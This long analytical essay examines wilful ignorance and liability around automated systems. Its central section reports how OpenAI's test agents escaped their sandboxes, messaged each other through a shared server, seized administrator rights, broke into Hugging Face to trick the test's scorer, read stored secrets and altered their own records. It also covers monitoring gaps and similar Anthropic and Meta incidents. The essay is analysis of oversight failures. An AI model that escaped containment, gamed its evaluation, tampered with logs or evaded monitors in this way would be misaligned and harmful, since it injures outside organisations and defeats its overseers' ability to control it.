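| Evaluation | Ran no accuracy tests before or during use | Test before use and at least yearly, under realistic conditions, and measure the error rate and any differences by race, sex, age or disability |
| Logging | Recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts | Record, for each output, any finding about whether it was wrong and any action that employees took |
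| Incident review | Kept enrolments active after hundreds of likely false matches | Investigate every complaint, and check the database monthly for pictures linked to two or more errors |

The order also required a yearly report to the board, which addresses the problem Blue Bell's directors had. The order's strictest rule barred Rite Aid from using a system without reliable scientific evidence that the outputs were likely to be accurate, so not knowing the error rate was itself a reason to switch the system off.

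### The case in 2026

The order is final but now has little practical effect. A federal judge signed it on 23 February 2024, though the FTC's website still lists the case as pending. Rite Aid went bankrupt again in 2025, and *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business* (Bacon, 2025) reported that it had closed its last 89 stores. According to ElevenFlo, a blog, its liquidation plan took effect on 31 December 2025. The ban would otherwise have lasted into 2029.

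The case is also a limited precedent, because a settlement binds only the parties and no court ruled on whether Rite Aid's conduct was unfair. The FTC has since become less willing to regulate AI in this way. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump told the agency to review its orders and seek to change any that unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant that could produce false product reviews, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). It does not appear to have reopened the Rite Aid order.

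The reasons for dropping the Rytr order apply less well to Rite Aid. The FTC objected to condemning a service merely because people could misuse it. Melissa Holyoak, then a commissioner, had earlier objected that unfairness "requires proof – not speculation – of harm", as quoted by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The Rite Aid complaint described people whom employees had actually searched and ejected. A company is probably still exposed to an unfairness claim if it fails to test an AI system that then injures identifiable customers. The current FTC is less likely to pursue a company if its untested system has not yet visibly hurt anyone.

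### An audit law with optional coverage

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) was meant to apply before anybody complained of harm. It took effect in July 2023 and covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor to test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The fine is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day.

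The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the women's impact ratio is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 may justify an investigation. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

The law applies only if the software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment, and the city's rules define this narrowly. The software qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. For example, a hospital needs an audit if it bases half of its hiring decision on a program's score and a quarter each on experience and references, but not if it uses the same program and weighs all three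 equally.

Only the employer knows what weights it uses, and the law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge its conclusion about whether the law applies. An employer may also misjudge its own practice. A recruiter with a thousand applications may officially treat the score as one factor among several but never open the applications with low scores. If an AI agent rejected applicants by itself, the employer would find it harder to claim that the law didn't apply, because it would be relying on the agent's output alone.

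### What the researchers found

*Null Compliance* (2024) is the main study of how employers responded. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the audit reports and 12 of the notices.

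These figures could understate or overstate how many employers publish audits. The students could have missed reports on obscure pages, and a follow-up email to employers turned up two more audits. But the researchers sampled from a list to which they had added employers already known to have published audits. Most employers on the list hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not apply to warehouses or restaurants.

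The study's title refers to the more basic difficulty that an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law or is not covered by it. Of the 26 employers that answered the follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers could therefore count only the employers that complied.

Later searches found more audits, but still not many. Metaxa (2025) and co-authors collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116.

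### Reasons for silence

Many employers had innocent reasons for not publishing an audit. Some used no such software, and others used it only for tasks the law does not cover, such as scheduling interviews. Some may not have known about the law, or may have been waiting for an auditor in what was then a new industry. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law. One employer told the Cornell researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

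There is also some evidence of concealment. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the results. Auditors also said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below the 0.8 threshold, but only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits did. Employers with bad results may have kept them private, although the researchers could not rule out measurement errors. The researchers also found that one employer had removed an audit with two low ratios from its website, but it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

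There is less evidence that lawyers advised this. *Null Compliance* suggests that lawyers may tell clients that ignoring the city's law is less risky than publishing numbers that a federal agency or a rejected applicant could use against them, but this is an inference from the incentives. The paper calculates that city fines for a violation lasting every day would total at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination suit could cost much more. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law*, a trade report from shortly after the law took effect, found only five companies with public results, even with tips from lawyers and auditors. According to its subtitle, the report explains how others avoid the law, but avoidance can include lawful steps such as giving the software less weight.

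Lawyers' published advice is more cautious. In a note to clients, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper tells employers to obtain a proper audit, publish the summary and keep records. It also suggests having outside lawyers review existing audits under legal privilege, which generally lets a client keep communications with its lawyers from an opponent. The firm is thus advising employers to look for problems, but also to control who else can see them. Lawyers would be more likely to give advice not to test at all in private, so its absence from public documents is weak evidence that they don't give it.

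An employer that commissions an audit and hides it knows the result, and if applicants later sue and obtain the report, it will be in a worse position than an employer that never did an audit. A cautious employer therefore has a reason to skip the audit, or to keep the software's official role small enough that it needs none. An employer that does either comes closer to chosen ignorance, but from outside it looks the same as one with nothing to audit.

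### A regulator that rarely looked

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints. Few complaints were likely, because applicants seldom know that software has scored them, let alone how much the score counted. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring software, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department.

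The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, though these were not necessarily violations and one company could account for several. The difference suggests that even companies that had published audits faced little scrutiny. Department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

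Enforcement may now become stricter. Sam Levine, the department's new head, ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau when it sued Rite Aid. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor has given the department more money, staff and technical expertise, and that algorithmic decisions are among Levine's early priorities. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use before the department asks about them.

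### Testing before harm and penalties after it

The FTC's approach was more effective at establishing that one company had failed to test, partly because Rite Aid could not exempt itself. Section 5 applies to nearly any business that deals with consumers, and the FTC could judge the company's conduct from its internal records. TD Bank likewise could not choose whether the bank laws covered it. New York employers, however, could often decide that their software was not the kind the law covers.

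The FTC's approach also came too late for the shoppers. The agency sued more than three years after Rite Aid switched the system off, and its complaint asked for an injunction but did not specifically seek compensation for the people employees had searched or ejected. New York's approach would be better for applicants if employers followed it, because a yearly test can reveal a biased tool before anyone proves an injury.

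But even a careful New York audit would miss much of what went wrong at Rite Aid, because it compares selection rates between groups and does not check whether the software is right about individuals. A program that scored applicants at random would be useless, but it would pass easily because its impact ratios would be close to 1 if enough people applied. The FTC's order required Rite Aid to measure both accuracy and differences between groups, under the conditions in which employees would use the system.

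The number of tests would probably rise if the city checked for itself which employers the law covers. *Null Compliance* recommends applying the law to any software that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer claims to give the result, and publishing all the audits in one place. Those changes would require new legislation or rules. In the meantime, the department has told the Comptroller that it will interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their software where appropriate, so that it no longer relies only on an employer's own description of its hiring process to decide whether the employer needs an audit.

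## OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

Unlike Rite Aid, which never tested its face-recognition system, OpenAI was running a test in July 2026 when its agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The company kept detailed records of what the agents did, and its staff had seen signs of trouble in May and June. But it discovered its own role only after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

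Most of the evidence about who noticed what comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Before publication, OpenAI asked outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check the report's key findings.

### The test

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an AI model can find and exploit security flaws in software. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that is supposed to have no contact with the internet or with other agents. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards, including software that stops its models from carrying out dangerous hacking, to measure what the models could do without them.

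A research model carried out most of the break-in. OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, carried out the rest. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so some may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

The agents could communicate because their sandboxes all had access to a shared server, Artifactory, from which they downloaded software packages. They found that they could leave messages on it, and later that they could use it to reach the internet.

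### What OpenAI knew and when

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for each other on the server, then reached the internet through it | A team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | On-call staff traced an alert to the test and advised that it need not stop |
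| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the takeover and rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed |
| 8–13 July | Got back online and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody appears to have noticed |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led responders to the test and then to Hugging Face |
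| 21 July | | OpenAI announced its role |

The first signs came from training runs rather than from ExploitGym. An agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it, and others found the note and began leaving their own. On 26 May, agents also created a repository on Hugging Face using login tokens that people had exposed online. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting that episode to the July attack. It does not say which team saw the forbidden internet access at about this time, or whom that team told.

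The alert of 27 June concerned a port sweep, in which software probes a network for open connections. The responders investigated and found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The agents had gained administrator rights the day before, and they kept them until the server failed a week later.

After that failure, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs of the takeover. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw that had given the agents control and reported it to the server's maker. But agents had reached the internet again within about a day of the tests restarting.

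*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the attack itself. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Agents also altered small parts of some of their own records, which makes the evidence slightly less reliable.

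By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stressed that OpenAI did not find out for another week. OpenAI did contact Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a worried customer.

Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of the server's credentials. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and that its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's server.

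### Why nobody stopped the agents

OpenAI's security tools monitored its networks and accounts and raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but they were not designed to judge what an agent was trying to do. OpenAI had another kind of monitoring for that. Its models write out their reasoning as they work, and a monitor, usually another model, can read it and flag signs of cheating or sabotage.

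According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already used such monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations involved in the attack. OpenAI says this was because it had concentrated on coding agents. It had switched off other safeguards because blocking an agent's hacking would spoil a test of how well it can hack. That reason does not apply to the monitors, since reading the agent's reasoning afterwards would not spoil the test.

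People had also seen enough to act without these monitors. OpenAI attributes their failure to act partly to weak procedures for passing on warnings. Strange behaviour by agents did not fit its categories of safety and security incidents, and it was not clear enough who had to respond or who could stop a run. The leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board, although the staff who investigated the June alert did. Blue Bell's directors were similarly unaware of the listeria results that its managers had.

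OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff let the run continue in June. One plausible reason is that hacking is expected during a hacking test, so an alert traced to the test can look like a false alarm.

### Running the monitors afterwards

After the incident, OpenAI ran its monitoring systems on the old records. One of them, auto-review, normally checks risky actions by OpenAI's coding product before they happen. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. OpenAI also concluded that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

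A wider search of millions of training and testing records found that during one of the research model's training runs, agents had increasingly probed the systems around them and serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. So the records contained evidence of a growing problem before the July tests began, but OpenAI had not checked them for it.

These results probably overstate what monitoring would have achieved, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that its own new reasoning monitors would have missed the most worrying of its incidents, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and in June nobody stopped the run.

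### Ignored warnings

Liability under hacking laws generally depends on what the hacker knew or intended. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins says what matters is "that you knowingly hack a website". A prosecutor might therefore try to show that OpenAI was wilfully blind to the attack.

On the published facts, that case looks weak. Nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI believed before 20 July that its agents were probably attacking Hugging Face. The best evidence is the agents' forbidden internet access in May, but seeing an agent online does not amount to knowing that it will break into a company six weeks later. The Model Penal Code's rule about high probability would not help much either, because it covers existing facts, and the attack had not yet happened in May and June. Combining what different employees knew, as prosecutors did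 with the Bank of New England, would establish that OpenAI knew its agents were escaping their sandboxes, but not that it knew of this attack.

There is also little sign of deliberate avoidance. OpenAI kept records detailed enough for outsiders to count the agents' messages, and its staff investigated each security alert. TD Bank's branches, by contrast, were told to stop reporting a suspicious customer. The decision not to run reasoning monitors on these tests comes closest to deliberate ignorance, but it would matter much more if someone had proposed running them and a manager had refused because of what they might reveal.

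Negligence is much easier to argue. OpenAI restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a server, and it did so without the reasoning monitors it used elsewhere. A plaintiff could call that reckless. OpenAI could answer that it had fixed the flaw it knew about and that the agents then used others that nobody knew about. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that it ignored a known flaw, but a less convincing reason for restarting without closer supervision.

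OpenAI's wording could matter in such a case. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". By writing "should", OpenAI came close to admitting that it was careless, not just that it could have responded earlier.

Outsiders have not checked the most important part of this account, which is what the team saw in May and why the run continued in June. Wijk and colleagues cannot confirm either, because they spent six days at OpenAI and read almost no records from before 7 July, and OpenAI's own investigation was outside their remit. Forlini points out that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. Internal emails could still show that somebody suspected an attack on outsiders and chose not to check, which would change the legal assessment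 considerably.

### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its more powerful Astra models, the requirement also covers ordinary use with tools. The monitors alert security and research staff, at any hour in the most serious cases. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

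In June, staff seem to have let the run continue because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the 30-minute rule, they now need a reason to let a run continue. An employee who ignored a serious alert would also be breaking the company's written rule, which would be good evidence of recklessness in a later case.

### How Anthropic and Meta found their incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found suspicious records on the first day and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic had held records of it for months before a search of about two days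 found them.

The cause was simpler than at OpenAI. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside firm called Irregular, was connected to the internet by mistake. In one case, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic acknowledged that watching the logs in real time, or reading them more thoroughly afterwards, would have helped.

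Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth break-in, from January, which the company found in August while collecting records to share with METR. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported it in September. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. A first scan selected 9.2 million of them for a Claude model to review, and the review found no other incidents as serious as the four already known. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had also tried to break into government websites during testing (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*).

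Anthropic corrected its explanation as well as its count. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, because the models had written that their targets were simulated. After a closer study, it concluded that the models had disregarded considerable evidence that the targets were real, and that its claims about what the models believed had been too strong. A quick incident review can give outsiders early warning but still get the cause wrong.

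Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* reported that Irregular had been running the test. Meta blamed the model's internet access on an error by its evaluation partner. Irregular had been investigating its own tests since Anthropic contacted it in late July, which may be how Meta's incident was discovered.

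### The investigations

On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI. They told it to preserve all its records of the break-in, including notes an agent had left for itself, according to Stan's *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Novaknown's *Alabama Put OpenAI’s Agent Escape Under Subpoena* (2026) reports that they also asked OpenAI to stop its most advanced hacking tests until it could show that the tests were under control. On 24 August, Alabama issued a subpoena and began investigating whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws.

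The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, as Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reported. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), summarising other news reports, says the agency is looking at unfair or deceptive practices and plans to request information from METR too.

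An unfairness case would not require proof that OpenAI knew about the attack, as the Rite Aid case illustrates. But it would require substantial injury to consumers, and the known victims were mostly companies. OpenAI also says the incident did not affect its customers' data. A deception case might be easier if the agency found that a company had made false claims about its safety precautions.

In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that this duty begins only when a company puts a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the research model. Regulators may still be able to apply the duty through GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI sells that model and agents running on it took part in the attack, although the version they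 used had fewer safeguards.

### Whether disclosure made things worse

OpenAI's case is a poor test of whether disclosure benefits a company, because OpenAI had little choice. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and had the name of OpenAI's server in its evidence, so it would probably have identified the source soon. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August, but the hold was part of OpenAI's own response to the incident, not a penalty for admitting it.

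Anthropic's case is a better test. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins, and might never have found out if it had not searched its records. Two months after Anthropic published the results, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating the company. The Record raised the possibility of criminal liability under computer misuse laws. Hugging Face, the FTC and the states could not have asked a company about incidents that nobody had discovered.

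This comparison has limits. The FTC's investigation includes unnamed companies, some of which may have disclosed nothing. The agency reportedly opened it in the summer, and it is unclear whether the disclosures were the cause. None of the inquiries appears to have produced a penalty so far. No AI company is known to have found a similar break-in, hidden it and later been exposed, and a company that did so would probably fare much worse than Anthropic has.

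Never searching the records is more tempting than finding a break-in and keeping quiet, because a company that hasn't looked can truthfully say it knows of no incident. Companies that searched and disclosed appear to have drawn more official attention so far than companies that did neither, although nobody knows how many of the latter had incidents to find.

The disclosures have made that silence somewhat harder to defend. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler told clients that two announcements in nine days established that "the risk is no longer hypothetical", though they did not establish an industry pattern. A company that runs similar tests now has a specific reason to check its own records, especially if Irregular built the test environment. If its managers discuss the risk and decide not to look, a court could more easily find that they suspected a problem and avoided confirming it.

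## Experiments and arguments about chosen ignorance

Managers who decide not to check an agent's records rarely write down why, so courts have to infer their reasons from emails and instructions. Economists and psychologists can study the same behaviour more directly by offering people free information about whom their choices will hurt and counting how many turn it down. Their results help explain why people avoid such information and how harshly others judge them for it. Philosophers have asked how much blame people deserve for avoiding it, and whether someone who arranges not to know is as culpable as someone who knows.

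### A free button

Most of this research builds on an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. They paired strangers anonymously and let one person in each pair, called the dictator, choose between two options. In the basic version, option A paid the dictator $6 and the other person $1, while option B paid them $5 each. Seventy-four percent of dictators chose B, which cost them $1 and earned the other person $4 more.

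In another version, A still paid the dictator $6 and B still paid $5, but the dictator didn't know what the other person would receive. There were two equally likely sets of payments.

| | If their interests conflicted | If their interests coincided |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Dictator $6, other person $1 | Dictator $6, other person $5 |
| Option B | Dictator $5, other person $5 | Dictator $5, other person $1 |

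Before choosing, the dictator could click a button to find out which set applied. Clicking was free, and anyone who cared about the other person had a reason to do it. Yet 44 percent of dictators did not click, according to *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann 2013). When interests conflicted, only 37 percent of dictators chose the fair option, half the share in the basic version. In those cases, three quarters of the dictators who clicked chose fairly, but none of those who did not click did.

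The small effort of clicking might have put some people off. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, made staying ignorant take as much effort as finding out by giving each dictator two folders, one that revealed the other person's payments and one that did not. Fifty-three percent still chose not to know, and where interests conflicted, the share of fair choices fell from 78 percent with full information to 22 percent. With only 54 students, half of them dictators, the exact percentages are unreliable, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

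### Excuses and inattention

Later experiments found the same pattern with a smaller average effect. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. Forty percent avoided information they could easily have obtained, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when the experimenters supplied the information. In their Scientific American article *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, Vu and Leib write that the data came from 22 studies and that generous choices fell from 55 to 39 percent.

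People may skip the button because ignorance gives them an excuse to be selfish, or because they overlook it, misunderstand it or don't bother. To test this, Vu's team compared people who asked for the information with people who received it automatically. Those who asked were seven percentage points more likely to choose generously. Vu and Leib conclude that confusion, laziness or indifference cannot fully explain why people skip the button, although they accept that some people missed it by accident.

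Their comparison is good evidence that people did not skip the button at random, but weaker evidence against indifference. Someone who will take the larger payment regardless has no use for the information. If such people skip the button, those who look will be more generous on average, even if nobody is seeking an excuse.

*Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (Exley and Kessler, 2023) reports six studies, with 6,421 participants, that tested the excuse theory more directly. In one version, both payments went to strangers, so the person choosing had nothing to gain and needed no excuse. Between 41 and 56 percent still did not look, compared with 62 to 73 percent in the ordinary version. By this measure, the wish to seem less selfish, to oneself or to others, accounted for only 14 to 34 percent of the avoidance.

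Exley and Kessler also tried a version in which both payments went to the person choosing, and 55 percent skipped the information even though it could only help them. With the amounts in this version, a person who chose A without looking could expect 90 cents, and a person who looked first could expect $1.05. Much of what looks like wilful ignorance in the laboratory is probably inattention, laziness or confusion.

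How the choice is presented also makes a large difference. When Exley and Kessler made people decide whether to look before they could do anything else, avoidance fell from 65 to 21 percent. *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) found rates of ignorance between 16 and 73 percent across 14 published articles, with a median of 44 percent. It also cites experiments that found no effect, including some with Norwegian participants. Requiring an active choice does not always reduce ignorance. Larson and Capra's participants had to open one of two folders, and about half still chose ignorance.

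Missing agent logs are ambiguous in the same way. Inattention is a plausible explanation if the software ships with logging off and nobody at the firm has looked at the setting. It is much less plausible if a manager was receiving the logs and had them turned off.

### Telling a machine to cheat

People can also distance themselves from wrongdoing by giving vague instructions. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked participants to report the results of ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point reported. Some of the 597 participants in the first experiment reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways.

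| Who reported | What the participant decided | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Which number to report after each roll | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Which number the machine should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Which set of examples to use: honest, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Where to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

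In a second experiment, 801 participants could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half delegated, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first experiment. Köbis and his co-authors explain the pattern by suggesting that people find it morally uncomfortable to ask for dishonesty explicitly. A participant who writes a rule has to state that a two should be reported as a six, whereas one who turns the dial towards profit doesn't have to specify how the machine should increase it.

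When the researchers asked other people what each of the trained machines would do, the most common answers were correct. The participants who chose dishonest examples probably also knew roughly what would happen, so the machine mainly gave them a way to avoid saying it explicitly.

Firms usually instruct AI agents in ordinary language. When Köbis and colleagues let participants instruct a machine this way, only about a quarter asked for cheating, close to the rate among those who wrote rules. Participants asked for cheating about as often when a person would report the rolls instead. In a separate tax experiment, where under-reporting income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, participants asked for slightly more cheating from machines than from people. The language models in these experiments carried out fully dishonest instructions much more often than human agents did, but the models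 included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so those rates are weak evidence about current agents.

In another study, participants chose an agent after seeing a series of its past reports, and they preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. Similarly, a collection firm that compares vendors only by how much money their agents recover may, without asking for any cheating, choose an agent that takes money from people who owe nothing.

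Köbis and his co-authors note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. That depends on whether anybody keeps the logs. A manager who gives an agent a profit target and then switches off its logs has avoided saying how the agent should reach the target and has removed the best record of what the agent did.

### From individuals to firms

Companies avoid information too. Konow mentions lenders who stopped documenting applicants' incomes before the 2007–08 financial crisis, and Serra Garcia and Szech (2019) mention managers who avoid learning about possible misconduct in their companies. But these examples are illustrations, and the experiments tested individuals playing for small sums.

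The effects of defaults and vague goals probably carry over to firms, since individual employees choose an agent's settings and write its instructions. Groups may make ignorance easier to maintain. Spiekermann argues that people keep convenient beliefs much more easily when everyone around them shares those beliefs. For example, an operations team that regards the agent's complaints queue as noise will reassure a new member who wonders about it.

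Responsibility is also easier to avoid in a group. In another version of their experiment, Dana, Weber and Kuang let several dictators decide together and gave the other person the fair payment if any one of them chose it. People behaved more selfishly. In *What's moral wiggle room?*, Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) attribute this result to shared responsibility, not to uncertainty about the outcome. Similarly, a firm's logs can remain unread when any of ten employees could open them, because each can leave it to the others.

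The explanation based on guilt is harder to apply to a company. Fahrenwaldt's team distinguish three ways in which uncertainty might make people more selfish: they expect less damage to their reputation, they think selfishness is more acceptable, or they expect to feel less guilty. A company has a reputation to protect, but only the people who work there can feel guilty. In the experiments, the person who made the choice also kept the money and felt any guilt that followed. In a company, the employee who switches off the logs may not share in the profit from the agent's mistakes, and the executive who does share in it may never have heard of the logs.

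Ignorance is also unusually easy to keep up in the laboratory, because the game ends after one decision and the other participant never complains. A firm that runs an agent for a year will receive complaints, refund requests and perhaps a letter from a regulator, and each is another occasion to look. A manager's claim that he overlooked a setting becomes less plausible as complaints accumulate. But pressing the button was free, while monitoring takes money and staff, so a firm has ordinary reasons not to look that the participants did not have.

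### How much others blame the ignorant

In *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?*, Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014) added a third person to the dictator game, who saw the dictator's decision and the resulting payments and could then punish the dictator. When the result was unfair, third parties punished dictators who had chosen to stay ignorant of the consequences less than those who had knowingly caused it. When the result was not unfair, they punished the ignorant dictators more than the informed ones. Bartling and colleagues conclude that wilful ignorance can deflect blame for harm, but that people also punish the ignorance itself.

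A manager who switches off an agent's logs would probably be punished less than the dictators who chose not to look. The third person in the experiment knew whether the dictator had looked, but outsiders seldom learn about a firm's logging unless something goes wrong. The manager will therefore usually escape punishment for not looking if the agent does no harm, and he may still be treated as leniently as the ignorant dictators were if it does.

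In questionnaire studies, too, people blame wilful ignorance less than knowledge but more than innocent ignorance. Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2025) review this research in *A Framework for Blaming Willful Ignorance* and suggest that when people hear that somebody avoided information, they infer what he already suspected, what he would have done if he had known, and what sort of person he is.

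In the 2023 experiments described in the review, Kirfel and Hannikainen found that people thought wilfully ignorant defendants knew more about their part in a crime than defendants who were ignorant by accident. People also saw the wilfully ignorant as more antisocial than the accidentally ignorant, but less antisocial than defendants who knew. These judgments required only that the defendant had suspected involvement in a crime, whether or not the suspicion was reasonable. The legal test is stricter, because the defendant must have believed the fact was highly probable. Jurors who follow their intuitions may therefore find wilful blindness more readily than the law allows, which makes the wording of the judge's instructions important.

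Another experiment in the review concerned a chief executive who launched a harmful product without knowing about the harm. When he had chosen not to find out, participants thought it more likely that he would have launched the product even if he had known. Whether his ignorance was deliberate mattered less once the researchers told participants what he would have done with the information. People also assign less blame when information was costly to get, and they hold someone less responsible for a bad outcome if that person had shown that they wanted to know. A deployer that tried to keep logs and failed can therefore expect more sympathy than one that never tried. A deployer that cites cost as an excuse will need the cost to have been real.

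Politicians talk about companies in similar terms. Kirfel and colleagues recall that in 2018, after Cambridge Analytica improperly obtained Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg admitted to Congress that Facebook should have been aware of the breach. Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that it was "in effect willful blindness" and also called it "heedless and reckless". Willful blindness and recklessness are both more serious kinds of fault than negligence, which Zuckerberg had come close to admitting.

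### The act that causes the ignorance

Surveys of how people assign blame cannot settle how much blame someone deserves. *Culpable Ignorance*, a 1983 article by the philosopher Holly Smith, addresses that question by separating two acts. The first, which Smith calls the benighting act, leaves the person ignorant, and it can be a failure to do something. The second is the harmful act he later commits without realising that it is wrong. In her example, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen, which damages its sight. He would have known the danger if he had read his medical journal.

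The doctor is to blame for not reading the journal, but it is less clear that he is also to blame for the treatment, since he was trying to help the baby. If blame depends on the bad motives or indifference that an act expresses, the treatment seems to reveal nothing bad about him beyond what neglecting the journal had already shown. But on that view he is no more to blame than a colleague who was equally lazy but never treated such a baby, which many people will find hard to accept.

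The operations director of the hypothetical collection firm committed his benighting act when he told the vendor to stop saving transcripts. Smith's analysis focuses on that order, which is useful because he made a definite decision on a particular day, just after hearing about two wrongful demands. But if he is to blame only for the order, his blame does not depend on how many people the agent went on to cheat.

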